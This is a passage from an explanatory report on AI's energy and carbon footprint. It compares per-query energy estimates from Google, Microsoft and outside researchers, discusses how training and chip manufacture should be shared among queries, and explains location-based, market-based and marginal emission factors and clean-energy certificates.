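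An open model's size and the length of its replies are not enough to predict its energy use. Yang and Armour compared two of Google's small Gemma models that wrote almost the same number of tokens, and one used 23 times as much energy as the other. Ranking models by token count put 18 to 24% of pairs in the wrong order for energy use. When they ran the same models on different hardware, energy use was between 0.5 and 2.2 times what it had been, but the models' ranking by energy use hardly changed. Tests on open models are therefore quite good for comparing those models, even on hardware unlike a company's own. An outsider who knew a closed model's size would still have only a loose idea of its energy use.

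### Metering a live service

Google could skip most of these assumptions because it owns the machines. Elsworth and colleagues, all of whom work for Google, describe the procedure:

1. They list every model that takes part in answering Gemini prompts, including small ones that sort and route requests.
2. They identify the machines that run each model, and record the power entering each machine and how long it sits idle.
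3. They multiply by the PUE of the site.
4. They divide the energy by the number of prompts each model served, over a day or longer.

The reported figure is then the average for the model that served the median prompt. Step 2 reflects the actual batch sizes and quiet hours, so neither has to be estimated.

The table compares the result for May 2025 with the same components in the 10% of Google's data centres that used the least energy per prompt.

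| Component | All data centres | Most efficient tenth |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 0.14 Wh | 0.10 Wh |
| Ordinary processors and memory | 0.06 Wh | 0.04 Wh |
| Idle machines | 0.02 Wh | 0.02 Wh |
| Building overhead | 0.02 Wh | 0.01 Wh |
| Total | 0.24 Wh | 0.17 Wh |

Elsworth and colleagues report two headline numbers from this, the full 0.24 Wh and a narrower 0.10 Wh. The narrower number counts only the chips in the most efficient data centres and is meant to resemble an academic benchmark. The full number is 2.4 times as high because it also includes the less efficient sites (a factor of 1.4) and the rest of the equipment (a factor of 1.7).

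Estimates of the second factor, the ratio of total energy to chip energy, are fairly close. The makers of AI Energy Score suggest adding 30% for processors and memory and then applying a PUE of 1.2, which multiplies chip energy by 1.56. Google measured 1.72, and the *MIT Technology Review* reporters used 2. Tenfold differences between estimates must therefore have another source, usually batching or the length of the reply.

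Google leaves out several things:

- the network between the user and the data centre
- networking inside the data centre, apart from links between chips in the same machine, which it considers negligible for a text prompt
- the user's own device
- training and data storage
- prompts that involve images or video, since the figure is for text only

These exclusions are all disclosed, and training has its own section below. Excluding networking is open to question. Oviedo and colleagues add 10% for it, based on an Nvidia design in which network switches account for about 8% of peak power, but that would only raise 0.24 Wh to 0.26 Wh.

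Google has an interest in a low number, and nobody outside the company has audited its meters. Tests on open models offer a partial check. Google's 0.10 to 0.14 Wh for chips lies between ML.ENERGY's 0.04 Wh for a 70-billion-parameter model and its 0.21 Wh for one with 405 billion. Google has not disclosed its model's size and uses chips of its own design, so the comparison cannot confirm its overall figure of 0.24 Wh, but it suggests the figure is plausible. Google's choice of boundary also adds to the figure's credibility, because the company could have published 0.10 Wh and cited the benchmarks as precedent if it had wanted only the smallest defensible number.

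### Microsoft's estimate from published speed tests

Oviedo and colleagues combine calculation and testing. They take the speed of open models from published tests on full servers, so batching is already in the data, and calculate

**energy per query = PUE × server power × tokens in the reply ÷ tokens per second**

Tokens per second here means the server's total output for all its users. A server with eight H100 chips draws up to 10.2 kilowatts and is assumed to run usually at about 70% of that. In one published test, such a server produced 2,050 tokens a second with Llama 3.1 405B. At a PUE of 1.2, a 300-token reply would then use 0.35 Wh. Another test of the same model, with the same input and output lengths, reached 3,662 tokens a second, or 0.20 Wh per reply. Different serving software can evidently change the estimate by a factor of nearly two.

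Because many inputs are uncertain, they ran the formula 10,000 times with randomly drawn reply lengths, server power and PUE. Their median of 0.31 Wh is for the three models with more than 200 billion parameters. With replies about 15 times longer, typical of reasoning models, the median rose to 3.91 Wh, and the middle half of the results ran from 2.15 to 7.05 Wh. DeepSeek-R1, which was built for reasoning, was well above that range at 10.6 Wh.

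These figures are more likely to be too low for longer replies. The speed tests stop at about 4,000 output tokens, and Oviedo and colleagues assume that speed stays constant after that, although they acknowledge that real servers slow down. Yang and Armour's finding about late tokens suggests that the slowdown matters. Mytton's *Energy use of AI inference* adds that agents spend a lot of time running code and searching files on ordinary processors. The Microsoft formula covers the processors in the AI server but not that extra work.

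#### Fleet overhead

The 0.31 Wh figure is also for a server that is always busy. When Oviedo and colleagues estimate the electricity for a whole service, they multiply by a further 1.31 to account for the rise and fall of demand over the day (1.08), networking (1.10) and spare machines (1.10). They do not apply this factor to the energy per query. Google's 0.24 Wh includes idle machines, so it would be fairer to compare it with about 0.41 Wh for Microsoft, which is 0.31 Wh multiplied by 1.31.

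Estimates also differ depending on whether they report the median or the mean. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that a billion ordinary queries would take 0.73 million kWh, a mean of 0.73 Wh each. That is more than twice their headline figure, which is the median from the same simulation.

#### Are other estimates 4 to 20 times too high?

The paper's best-known claim is that estimates based on non-commercial conditions overstate energy use by a factor of 4 to 20. Oviedo and colleagues get this range by comparing other estimates with their own. After an adjustment for storing the parameters at 8 bits, AI Energy Score's result for Llama 3.1 70B is 11 times their median for that model. The International Energy Agency's estimate for Mixtral 8x22B, another open model, is about 20 times theirs.

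All the authors work for Microsoft, which sells AI services, so the conclusion suits their employer. But the claim holds up well for a busy service answering short questions. They used public data and open models, and independent measurements support them. ML.ENERGY measured 0.21 Wh for Llama 3.1 405B, counting only the chips. Multiplying by Google's factor of 1.72 to include the other equipment gives 0.36 Wh, close to the 0.39 Wh that Oviedo and colleagues calculated for the same model.

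De Vries's figure is high mainly because of the 2,000-token replies it assumes. Oviedo and colleagues' explanation is less convincing. They list the figure as an estimate for "non-production conditions", without batching, but Patel and Ahmad were modelling ChatGPT as a commercial service. Their inputs imply that each server wrote about 1,250 tokens a second on average. That is many times faster than a model of that size could write for one user on those chips, so they must have assumed batching.

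### Estimating closed models from outside

Most people use models that neither they nor academics can download. An outsider can still send such a model a question and time the answer. The method that Jegham and colleagues used at the University of Rhode Island is based on these timings.

Estimating a reply's energy use from how long it takes requires assumptions about the number of requests on the server, the make of the chips and the power they draw. Suppose, for illustration, that a model writes 60 tokens a second, so a 300-token reply takes five seconds, and that its server draws 7 kilowatts. The server uses 9.7 Wh in those five seconds. The reply's portion is about 0.3 Wh if it shares the server with 29 others and nearly 1 Wh if it shares with only nine, though the user sees the same speed in both cases.

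Jegham and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o uses 0.42 Wh for a reply of 300 tokens, while Epoch AI estimated 0.3 Wh for a reply of 500. Per token, the first estimate is more than twice as high. This is still a modest gap, given that both groups had to guess the hardware and the size of the model. Guessing is riskier for a new model such as GPT-5, because there are fewer clues about either.

CLEER, which the Sustainable AI Group released in September 2026, uses measurements of open models to estimate the energy use of closed ones. Its researchers ran more than 20 open models on known hardware in over 2,400 tests, with different batch sizes and server settings. They match each closed model with the open models whose observed performance is most similar, and use the power measurements from those open models to estimate a range for the closed model's energy per token.

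This method depends on how closely the open models' energy use matches that of the closed ones. Similar benchmark scores would be a poor basis for pairing them. In Yang and Armour's tests, most models used far more energy than another model that scored at least as well, typically 2.6 to 4.8 times as much and in one case 27 times. Speed is a better guide, but it has the same weakness as in the Rhode Island method, because a server can deliver the same speed to each user while serving quite different numbers of users.

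CLEER's researchers measured power under many settings, so they can give a range where Jegham and colleagues had to assume a value. The comparisons between models should also be more reliable than the absolute figures, because an error in the assumed overhead affects every model alike. The Sustainable AI Group estimates that the choice of model can change energy use more than 30-fold for the same task, and that the most capable models from each company use nearly four times as much as the light ones. The group gives every model the same number of tokens in these comparisons to isolate energy per token, so a model that tends to write more will use more energy in practice.

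In about one in five of CLEER's comparisons between two models, the cheaper model had the higher estimated energy use. This is a reason for caution about estimates that rely on price, including Couch's rates for coding agents, which Hausfather also used. Those rates rest partly on Anthropic's prices for different kinds of token on the same service. Using prices this way is safer than using them to compare rival models, but the caution still applies.

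CLEER cannot serve as an independent check on Google. Outsiders have no tool for measuring the energy use of Google's own chips, so the Sustainable AI Group starts its Gemini estimates from Google's published figure for chip energy. It also calibrates the wider method against the few figures that companies have disclosed. Any agreement between CLEER's estimate for a model and its maker's figure is therefore partly a result of using company data.

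The group also has commercial interests, though they differ from Google's or Microsoft's. It is an advisory company that plans to offer a feed of energy data for carbon accounting, so it benefits from demand for such estimates. It has published its data and a technical report, so others can test the method on open models whose energy use they can measure.

Outsiders can check some figures much more thoroughly than others. Anyone with the right hardware can repeat the tests on open models. Anyone can also redo the calculations by de Vries, Epoch AI and Microsoft with different inputs, but outsiders cannot find out which inputs are right for ChatGPT. They have to take Google's figure largely on trust and Altman's entirely on trust.

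A company could settle much of this without revealing its model. AI Energy Score's *Submission Portal* lets the owner of a closed model run the benchmark privately and upload the logs, and the organisers promise to publish only the energy results. The benchmark would still handle one request at a time, so the results would help buyers compare models but wouldn't show how much energy the live service uses. Heatmap News' *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (September 2026) reported that no AI company had published how its models compare on energy use. Boris Gamazaychikov, who helped create AI Energy Score and now runs the Sustainable AI Group, told Heatmap News that he hopes companies that think CLEER is wrong will prove it with their own data.

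## Adding the share of training and hardware

A query's share of the training and hardware footprint depends on the size of that footprint and the number of queries that share it. Published totals differ widely. Some authors count only the final training run, while others add failed runs, experiments, the computing that staff do during development, and the manufacture of the chips.

### The estimate that was 88 times too high

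The best-known claim about training is that one AI model emits as much carbon as five cars over their lifetimes, fuel included. It goes back to *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019), which estimated that training a standard translation model, Transformer (big), emitted 192 pounds of CO2e, or 87 kg. The five-car figure, 284 tonnes, was the paper's estimate for an **architecture search**, in which software tries thousands of model designs and keeps the best. Google researchers had run such a search and found a more efficient design, the Evolved Transformer.

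Strubell and colleagues knew that the search had taken 979 million training steps. They multiplied this by the time and power that a full-size model needs per step on eight Nvidia P100 chips in an average data centre. Two years later, in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) put the search's emissions at 3.2 tonnes. Most of this group came from Google, and it included everyone who had run the search.

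| Correction | Divides the estimate by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | | 284 t |
| The search tested a smaller model | 2.3 | 122 t |
| Each step used an eighth as much text, so one chip did the work of eight | 8 | 15.2 t |
| Google's own chips do more work per watt | 3.3 | 4.6 t |
| Google's data centre had a PUE of 1.10, not 1.58 | 1.4 | 3.2 t |

The local grid's emission factor was almost the same as the American average, so location in that sense made no difference.

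Only the first two corrections, a factor of 18.7 together, fix a mistake. Strubell and colleagues assumed full-size training, but the Google researchers had run the search on a small stand-in for the real task to save money. The remaining factor of 4.7 is the difference between Google's data centre and an average American one, which Strubell and colleagues had said they were modelling. They could not have modelled Google's chips, because no public figures existed for the power those chips drew. It is therefore fairer to say that their estimate was 19 times too high than 88 times. Patterson and colleagues concede that their own colleagues had scattered the necessary details over several parts of the search paper.

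Strubell does not seem to have published a rebuttal, and Patterson and colleagues thank her for suggestions on their paper. *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025), which she co-wrote, is the closest thing to a reply. Its passage on the five cars argues that journalists treated an estimate for a rare, large procedure as a figure for AI training in general, but does not address the misread search. It also argues that developers have since reported much larger totals for ordinary language models. Google reported about 1,248 tonnes for its Gemma models, and Meta reported 11,390 tonnes for Llama 3, which is 40 times the five-car figure.

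Both sides agree that the 284 tonnes is often misread as the emissions from training one model. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) write in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* that published estimates have been 100 to 100,000 times too high. The top of that range probably comes from this misreading. In the 2021 paper, training one Evolved Transformer on Google's chips emits 2.4 kg, after a deduction for clean power that Google bought.

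### From the final run to the whole project

Strubell and colleagues' second result has held up better. They went through the logs of one of their own language-processing models and found 4,789 training jobs over about six months. Training the model once emitted 39 pounds of CO2e, and the whole project emitted 78,468 pounds, about 2,000 times as much.

Later studies of larger models found smaller ratios. *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model* (Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat, 2023) put the final training run of the open model BLOOM at 24.7 tonnes, counting only the power the computers drew for the work itself. Adding equipment manufacture and the rest of the electricity, including what the machines used while idle, brought the total to 50.5 tonnes. *BLOOM* (2022), the paper that introduced the model, estimates that final training caused only about 37% of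 the project's computing emissions and trial runs and evaluation caused the rest. If the 37% refers to the 25 tonnes given in the same paper, the whole project's computing emitted about 67 tonnes.

These totals are low partly because the electricity was clean. BLOOM's final training took a third as much electricity as GPT-3's but emitted about a twentieth as much carbon. An outsider who guesses the location wrong will be far off. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) assumes the wrong location for BLOOM and estimates its emissions at 220 tonnes.

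The most complete accounts come from the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit that develops the open OLMo models. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) covers models of up to 13 billion parameters. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) covers Olmo 3, whose larger model has 32 billion parameters.

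| Tonnes of CO2e | Earlier OLMo models | Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | 312 | 647 |
| Development: experiments, tuning, failed runs | 159 | 2,757 |
| Generating artificial training data | not listed | 675 |
| Hardware manufacture | 22 | 172 |
| Total | 493 | 4,251 |

The 2026 paper contrasts development's 82% share of computing time for Olmo 3 with "about 50%" for the earlier models. The two percentages are not comparable because the earlier one is relative to final training alone, not to the total. As a share of the combined emissions from final training and development, development rose from 34% to 81%. The growth in the total is overstated, because the 2025 study counted only the power drawn by the AI chips, while the 2026 study multiplied chip power by 1.74 to include the rest of the equipment.

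Morrison and colleagues attribute the higher development share to the number of stages training now has. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further to follow instructions and to reason, and each stage needs its own experiments. Training a model to reason is particularly demanding because the model has to write huge numbers of long practice answers. For the larger Olmo 3 model, the final training stages took 17 times as much energy for the reasoning version as for the ordinary version.

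Commercial developers seem to have a similar balance between development and final training runs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final runs of released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's research computing budget in 2024. Its estimates for the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai are 22.6% and 12.3%. These are shares of spending, and experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do. Because idle chips cost money but do no work, development's share would be smaller if measured in computation, not larger as Morrison and colleagues conclude. The difference may be slight for energy. For Olmo 3, development took 82.2% of chip hours and 80.9% of chip energy.

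The electricity used to develop a current model is therefore probably several times the figure for its final training run alone. The exact multiple is hard to estimate for a company because some of its research leads to no product or to several, and any division of that research's electricity between models is a matter of convention.

### Making the chips

The emissions from manufacturing hardware, or **embodied emissions**, are the least certain part of the total because Nvidia does not publish them for its AI chips. For the OLMo models, Morrison and colleagues used the BLOOM study's figure of 3,700 kg of CO2e for an eight-chip server, or 463 kg per chip. Spread over four years of continuous use, that comes to 0.013 kg per chip-hour. A chip used only half the time over those four years would have twice the embodied emissions per hour of use.

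On these numbers, manufacturing makes up about 4% of both OLMo totals, but the share depends heavily on how clean the electricity is. Electricity for an H100 chip in the Olmo 3 cluster in Texas, including the chip's share of the server and building, causes about 0.42 kg of CO2e an hour, and manufacturing adds 3%. If the electricity were as clean as BLOOM's, it would cause about 0.07 kg an hour, and manufacturing would be about 15% of the total. As companies move to cleaner power, the manufacturing figure will matter more, and nobody outside the chip industry can check it.

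### Mistral's assessment

Mistral AI is the only company in the opening table that published a footprint for a whole commercial model alongside its figure per reply. Its assessment of Mistral Large 2 follows a method from the French standards body AFNOR and international rules for life-cycle assessment. It uses the average emissions of local grids, not clean-power contracts, and counts server manufacturing as well as the electricity for chips, ordinary processors and cooling. Besides carbon and water, it covers the depletion of metals and minerals, measured as an equivalent weight of the scarce metal antimony. Two outside firms, Resilio and Hubblo, reviewed the assessment, and Mistral's partner Carbone 4 describes their review as an independent audit.

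| | Total to January 2025 | One 400-token reply | Replies that would add up to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon | 20,400 t CO2e | 1.14 g | 17.9 billion |
| Water | 281,000 cubic metres | 45 mL | 6.2 billion |
| Metals and minerals | 660 kg antimony equivalent | 0.16 mg | 4.1 billion |

The last column is simple division and does not come from Mistral.

It is unclear what the totals cover. Mistral calls them the footprint of *training* Large 2, but also says the model generated them "after 18 months of usage". The Decoder's *Mistral AI publishes the first comprehensive life cycle assessment* takes them to cover both training and 18 months of operation. That cannot be quite right, since Mistral released Large 2 only in July 2024. Mistral recommends that developers calculate the share of a model's footprint that comes from answering requests, but it treats publishing that share as optional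 and has not published its own.

The table gives a rough upper limit on the carbon from use, if the totals include use and all use resembled the published reply. The model can then have produced at most 4.1 billion such replies, because more would have exceeded the total for metals and minerals by themselves. That many replies would have emitted 4,700 tonnes, or 23% of the carbon. Creating the model would then account for at least three quarters of the carbon, or at least 3.8 g for each reply up to that date, which is over three times the published 1.14 g. The limit would not hold if business customers ran the model on very different hardware from Le Chat's.

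### Dividing the total among queries

The share per query depends at least as much on the number of queries as on the total being divided. Olmo 3's final training runs, for example, used about 1.95 million kWh, and the whole project used about 12.3 million. A modestly successful model might answer a billion queries in its lifetime, or a million a day for a little under three years. ChatGPT receives 2.5 billion requests a day, or 100 billion in 40 days.

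| Energy to be divided | Per query, over 1 billion | Per query, over 100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | 1.9 Wh | 0.02 Wh |
| Whole project | 12.3 Wh | 0.12 Wh |

If answering a query takes 0.3 Wh, the project's share is either 40 times that amount or less than half of it. The highest and lowest of the four entries differ by a factor of about 600, although all four describe the same models.

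An author who publishes such a share while a model is in service has to forecast how much people will use it. For open models, nobody can count total use even later, because anyone can run a copy and other developers build new models on top of them.

Efficient serving also raises training's share of a model's emissions. Morrison and colleagues calculated that using OLMo 2 7B would emit as much as its final training after about 1 billion requests if they arrived one per second, and after about 21 billion if they all arrived at once and the chip could process them in large batches.

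Some authors avoid the forecast by looking at how the industry divides its computing between training and inference at a given time. Patterson and colleagues cite a 2019 Nvidia estimate that 80 to 90% of the work was inference. On that split, training would add 11 to 25% to the energy of each query. The estimate predates ChatGPT, and both the number of users and the amount of research have grown enormously since.

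Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) estimates that a 100-word message to a free chatbot takes about 0.6 Wh, "including a share of the upfront energy cost of developing the model". That is twice Epoch AI's 2025 estimate for GPT-4o, which covered only servers and overhead. Ostrovsky does not say how much of the 0.6 Wh comes from development, and the typical model and request have also changed, so the whole difference cannot be attributed to development. Even with development included, the message takes less energy than a microwave oven uses in ten seconds.

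### Whether today's users should bear past training

Google leaves training out of its figure for a Gemini prompt, and there is a respectable argument for doing so. A user who decides not to send a message saves the electricity needed to answer it, but can't recover the resources already used in training. For someone deciding whether to ask one more question, the right figure for past training is therefore zero.

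Patterson and colleagues compare an architecture search to a supercomputer simulation that improves the design of an LED light bulb, and say it would be wrong to include the simulation in the footprint of every bulb. The analogy is an argument against adding the whole simulation to each bulb's footprint, as the five-cars headlines did with the search, but not against dividing it among all the bulbs. Patterson and colleagues themselves divide the training footprint of a translation model among its two billion potential users, and find that each user's share is smaller than the footprint of a text message.

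The argument for including training in users' footprints is that companies train models in order to sell them. If no user's footprint includes training, their combined footprints fall short of what the industry emits, and for a model with few users, like Olmo 3, they would leave out most of the model's emissions. An attributional account is supposed to add up to the total, so it has to assign training to somebody. Users are the obvious choice, though the account could also assign training to the company's shareholders.

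Past training is over, but a consequential account of ChatGPT's growth should still include the later training it led to. One message does not affect how much training OpenAI does, but growth from 50 million weekly users in 2023 to about a billion in June 2026 gave the company both the money and a reason to train larger models. The training caused by this growth would be much harder to estimate than a share of a known total, because nobody can observe how much would have gone ahead anyway.

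Later savings also complicate the accounting. The search that produced the Evolved Transformer emitted 3.2 tonnes, and Google estimates that the new design then saved 48.5 tonnes in training a single chatbot, Meena. Whether the search added to emissions or reduced them overall depends on whether Google would have trained Meena at the same size with the older design without the search.

When the footprint of training is divided among users, the footprint per query falls as use rises. A company could therefore report steady improvement because its chatbot was becoming more popular, even as its total emissions grew. Biofuel regulators face a similar problem when they choose how many years of fuel production to count when spreading out the emissions from clearing land. For AI, the safest practice is to publish the training total, the energy per query and the number of queries separately, so that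 readers can do the division themselves. Mistral has published something close to a training total, but its figures per reply cover carbon, water and materials, not energy.

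## Converting electricity into carbon emissions

For 2024, Google could choose between two emission factors, 94 g and 345 g of CO2e per kilowatt-hour. Both apply to the same data centres and follow the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the standard that most large companies use to report their emissions.

### Three kinds of emission factor

The 345 g is a **location-based** factor, the average for the grids where Google's data centres are. Each grid's factor is the emissions of its power stations divided by the electricity they generate. This is the right factor for measuring how polluting the electricity is where the computers run.

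The 94 g is a **market-based** factor, which reflects the kind of power a company has paid for through its contracts. If Google has bought wind or solar power to match a kilowatt-hour, that kilowatt-hour counts as zero emissions, and only the unmatched kilowatt-hours get an ordinary factor.

A **marginal** factor is the change in emissions from using one more or one fewer kilowatt-hour. Anyone deciding whether to use more AI or build another data centre needs this factor, which Elsworth and colleagues do not give. Attributional accounting uses location-based and market-based factors, while consequential accounting uses marginal factors.

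The table applies three factors to Google's 0.24 Wh prompt and then adds the 0.010 g that Elsworth and colleagues count for hardware.

| Source of electricity | Factor | Electricity only | With hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's contracts (market-based, 2024) | 94 g per kWh | 0.023 g | 0.033 g |
| Local grids (location-based, 2024) | 345 g per kWh | 0.083 g | 0.093 g |
| A gas plant at the data centre | 640 g per kWh | 0.154 g | 0.164 g |

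Google's published 0.03 g is the first total, rounded. The location-based factor would have given 0.09 g, and running the prompt on the gas plant would have given five times the published figure. The 640 g per kWh assumes a fairly inefficient plant. An efficient modern gas plant emits about 400 g per kWh or less, which would lower the last total to about 0.11 g.

The choice of emission factor explains part of the gap between Google and Mistral AI. Mistral used grid averages, and its 1.14 g per reply is about 35 times Google's market-based total but only 12 times its location-based total. The choice also affects how much Google's emissions appear to have fallen. In a year, its market-based factor fell from 135 to 94 g per kWh, while its location-based factor fell from 366 to 345 g per kWh. Emissions from the electricity for the median prompt therefore fell 47-fold by Google's method, but would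 have fallen about 35-fold with grid averages.

### Certificates and power purchase agreements

Companies lower their market-based factor with **energy certificates**. Each one proves that a power plant generated one megawatt-hour of a particular kind of electricity.

1. A solar farm feeds a megawatt-hour into the grid, and a registry issues one certificate to its owner.
2. The owner sells the electricity. Once it is in the grid, nobody can tell it from any other electricity.
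3. The owner sells the certificate to a company, either with the electricity or separately. A certificate sold separately is **unbundled**.
4. The company cancels the certificate in the registry, so that nobody else can use it.
5. The company counts one megawatt-hour of its own consumption as free of emissions.

Companies usually match certificates to consumption over a whole year. Suppose a data centre uses 1,000 MWh in June and 1,000 MWh in December, and its owner buys all the certificates from a solar farm that generates 1,600 MWh in June and 400 MWh in December. Over the two months the certificates equal the consumption, so the company reports 100% renewable electricity and no emissions. But 600 MWh of the December consumption, which may have come from gas or coal, was matched with certificates from June. If the company could match only within the same month, it would report 1,400 of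 the 2,000 MWh, or 70%, as renewable.

Annual matching has some basis, because the surplus solar power in June did replace other generation. It works well if a kilowatt-hour of solar power in June prevents as much emissions as a kilowatt-hour used in December causes. That becomes less likely as a grid adds solar farms that all generate at the same time.

Google's figures show how much the calculation period matters. Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report* on Alphabet, Google's parent company, puts the renewable share of the company's electricity at 100% for 2025, calculated over the year. Google also tracks how much of its electricity is carbon-free hour by hour on the same grid. *How AI quietly rewrote Big Tech's climate promises* (Cruz, 2026) puts that share at about 65% in 2025, compared with 66% in 2024.

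A **power purchase agreement** is a long-term contract, often for 10 to 20 years, in which a company agrees to buy the output of a particular plant at a set price. Many are purely financial. If the agreed price is $40 per MWh and the market price is $30, the company pays the plant's developer the $10 difference for each MWh. If the market price is $50, the developer pays the company $10. Customers on the plant's local grid use the electricity, and the company gets the certificates. These certificates are treated like unbundled ones in emissions accounts, but the agreement also gives the developer a predictable income, which helps it borrow the money to build the plant.

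#### Double counting

If one company claims all the wind power on a grid, the other customers should not count any of it. For example, a grid that supplies 400 MWh from wind and 600 MWh from gas, with the gas emitting 500 g of CO2 per kWh, emits 300 tonnes in total, or an average of 300 g per kWh. One company uses 400 MWh, buys all the wind certificates and reports zero emissions. The other customers use 600 MWh, and if they apply the grid average, they report 180 tonnes, so nobody reports the remaining 120 tonnes.

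The remedy is a **residual mix**, a grid average that leaves out the power others have already claimed. In the example it would be 500 g, and the reports would again add up to 300 tonnes. According to the notes to Alphabet's figures, comprehensive residual mixes exist only for Europe, and double counting may occur elsewhere. For the United States, Amazon uses a partial residual mix that removes only sales certified by the Green-e scheme, according to a second Ernst & Young report of the same name. A market-based figure for an American data centre may therefore be correct for the buyer even though all customers' figures together add up to less than the actual emissions.

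### The gap for whole companies

Companies report their emissions in three groups. Scope 1 is mostly fuel they burn themselves, Scope 2 is mainly the electricity they buy, and Scope 3 is the rest of their supply chain and the use of their products. The table shows Scope 2 emissions for all of each company's operations, including those unrelated to AI. Microsoft's figures are from its *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026), and Meta's are from its *Independent Accountants' Review Report* (2025).

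| Company and year | Location-based | Market-based | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Alphabet), 2025 | 15.1 million t | 2.8 million t | 5.4 |
| Microsoft, year to June 2025 | 12.0 million t | 2.7 million t | 4.4 |
| Amazon, 2025 | 21.8 million t | 3.7 million t | 5.8 |
| Meta, 2024 | 6.0 million t | 0.001 million t | about 4,400 |

For the first three companies together, contracts and certificates reduce a location-based total of 49 million tonnes by about 40 million. Meta's ratio is very large only because it had matched nearly all its electricity. *Meta contemplates net-zero timeline reset* (Clancy, 2026) puts Meta's 2025 emissions across all three scopes at 11.9 million tonnes when its contracts are counted and 21.7 million on the location-based method.

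The gap between Google's emissions per kWh calculated with grid averages and with its electricity contracts has widened since it published the Gemini figure. Dividing its 2025 emissions by its total energy use gives roughly 344 g per kWh with grid averages and 64 g with contracts. Both figures are slightly too low because the energy total includes some fuel. Under Google's contract-based method, the electricity for the same 0.24 Wh prompt would now account for about 0.015 g of emissions, even though the grids Google uses are no cleaner than before.

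A single worldwide factor also hides large differences between regions. In North America, Google's location-based emissions are 15 times its market-based emissions. In Asia-Pacific they are 1.2 times as high, and the region accounts for two thirds of the company's market-based total. S&P Global (2026) puts the carbon-free share of Google's electricity there at 13% and points to the shortage of land for wind and solar farms in places like Singapore and Taiwan.

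Ressel, of the campaign group Kairos Fellowship, told Computer Weekly that Google could report a 12% fall in data-centre energy emissions only because it reported market-based emissions and nothing else. That is wrong as worded, since Google publishes both market-based and location-based totals. But Google did choose the lower, market-based factor for its Gemini figure of 0.03 g, and few people who quote that figure know that a higher factor exists.

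Cruz compared the companies' own totals, which mostly include the benefit of contracts, with those for the baseline years of their climate targets. Microsoft and Amazon were both 58% above their baselines, Meta 60% and Google 81%. Meta's figure was for 2024, and its newer total would make the increase about 130%. Much of this growth comes from constructing data centres and buying equipment, which electricity certificates do not cover, so it still appears under market-based accounting.

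### Whether the contracts add clean power

The companies reply that their contracts finance plants that would not otherwise exist. Google's *2026 Environmental Report* lists agreements signed in 2025 for over 12 gigawatts of "net-new" clean energy, more than in the previous two years combined. ESG Today's *Google Cuts Operational Emissions, But Says Moonshot Climate Goals "Getting Harder"* reports that Google's electricity use rose 37% in 2025 while its Scope 1 and 2 emissions fell 2%, a drop the company credits largely to these purchases. If a developer could not have borrowed the money to build a plant without Google's contract, Google has a good claim to the plant's clean power.

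The defence is much weaker for unbundled certificates bought on short contracts. An existing wind farm earns most of its money from electricity, so it will run whether or not anyone buys the certificate. Microsoft now largely agrees. In February 2025 it stopped using what it calls spot certificates, which are unbundled and arrive within two years of the contract. ESG Today's *Microsoft's Carbon Footprint Jumps 25% as AI Buildout Challenges Climate Goals* quotes the company calling them "non-additional", meaning they add no clean power. Microsoft wants to spend the money on new plants instead.

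Location-based emissions from Microsoft's electricity rose 21% in a year, in line with its growth, while market-based emissions rose more than tenfold, from 0.26 million to 2.7 million tonnes. Most of the tenfold increase must come from the change in purchasing, because electricity use grew by only about a quarter. Microsoft's *Responsibly building the AI future* (2026) puts Scope 2 at 13% of the company's emissions, up from nearly 2%. The year before, Microsoft had reported electricity emissions at one thirty-eighth of the level implied by the grid average, partly because it counted certificates that it now considers ineffective.

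A 2022 study in *Nature Climate Change* by Anders Bjørn and colleagues supports the doubts about certificates. It examined 115 companies with climate targets, whose reported emissions from electricity fell by about 31% between 2015 and 2019. Without the reductions claimed through certificates, the fall was about 10%. The researchers did not test whether the certificates had led anyone to build a wind farm, but relied on earlier research suggesting this was unlikely.

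Long-term purchase agreements are harder to judge. In a 2024 paper in *Joule*, Qingyu Xu and colleagues at Princeton simulated which power plants investors would build if large customers bought clean electricity in different ways. Annual matching barely changed long-run emissions, because customers could buy from cheap wind and solar farms that would have been built anyway. Hourly matching did reduce emissions, but cost more. A simulation like this assumes that investors build whatever is profitable. Real developers often can't get a loan without a long contract, so it may understate what purchase agreements achieve. Even so, it's a good reason not to assume that every megawatt-hour bought under contract reduces emissions.

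Clean energy contracts also create a timing problem, because data centres are using electricity before all the contracted projects are generating it. Meta has contracted more than 30 gigawatts of clean energy, but less than half of it is generating yet, as Harder (2026) reports in *Meta rethinks climate goal as AI emissions soar 45%*.

Google estimates that it avoided 58 million tonnes of CO2e in 2025 through efficient equipment, efficient software and clean energy, compared with a scenario in which it took no action. That is nearly four times the location-based emissions from all the electricity it bought, so emissions in the scenario must be much higher, probably because the same work runs on less efficient machines. The estimate is almost useless as evidence that clean-energy contracts work.

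Google began using hourly certificates in 2025. Trellis' *Google's AI expansion weighs heavily on climate goals* explains that they should encourage storage and plants that can run at any hour, such as geothermal and nuclear. Hourly certificates also fit a proposed revision of the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, discussed in its own section below.

### Marginal factors and on-site gas

A **short-run marginal factor** is the emissions from generating one more kWh with the existing power plants. Suppose a grid gets 60% of its electricity from nuclear and wind, which already run as much as they can, and 40% from gas at 450 g per kWh. The average is 180 g per kWh. If someone switches on another server, a gas plant burns more gas to supply it, so the extra electricity emits 450 g per kWh. On a windy night when turbines are idle for lack of demand, the extra electricity might emit almost nothing.

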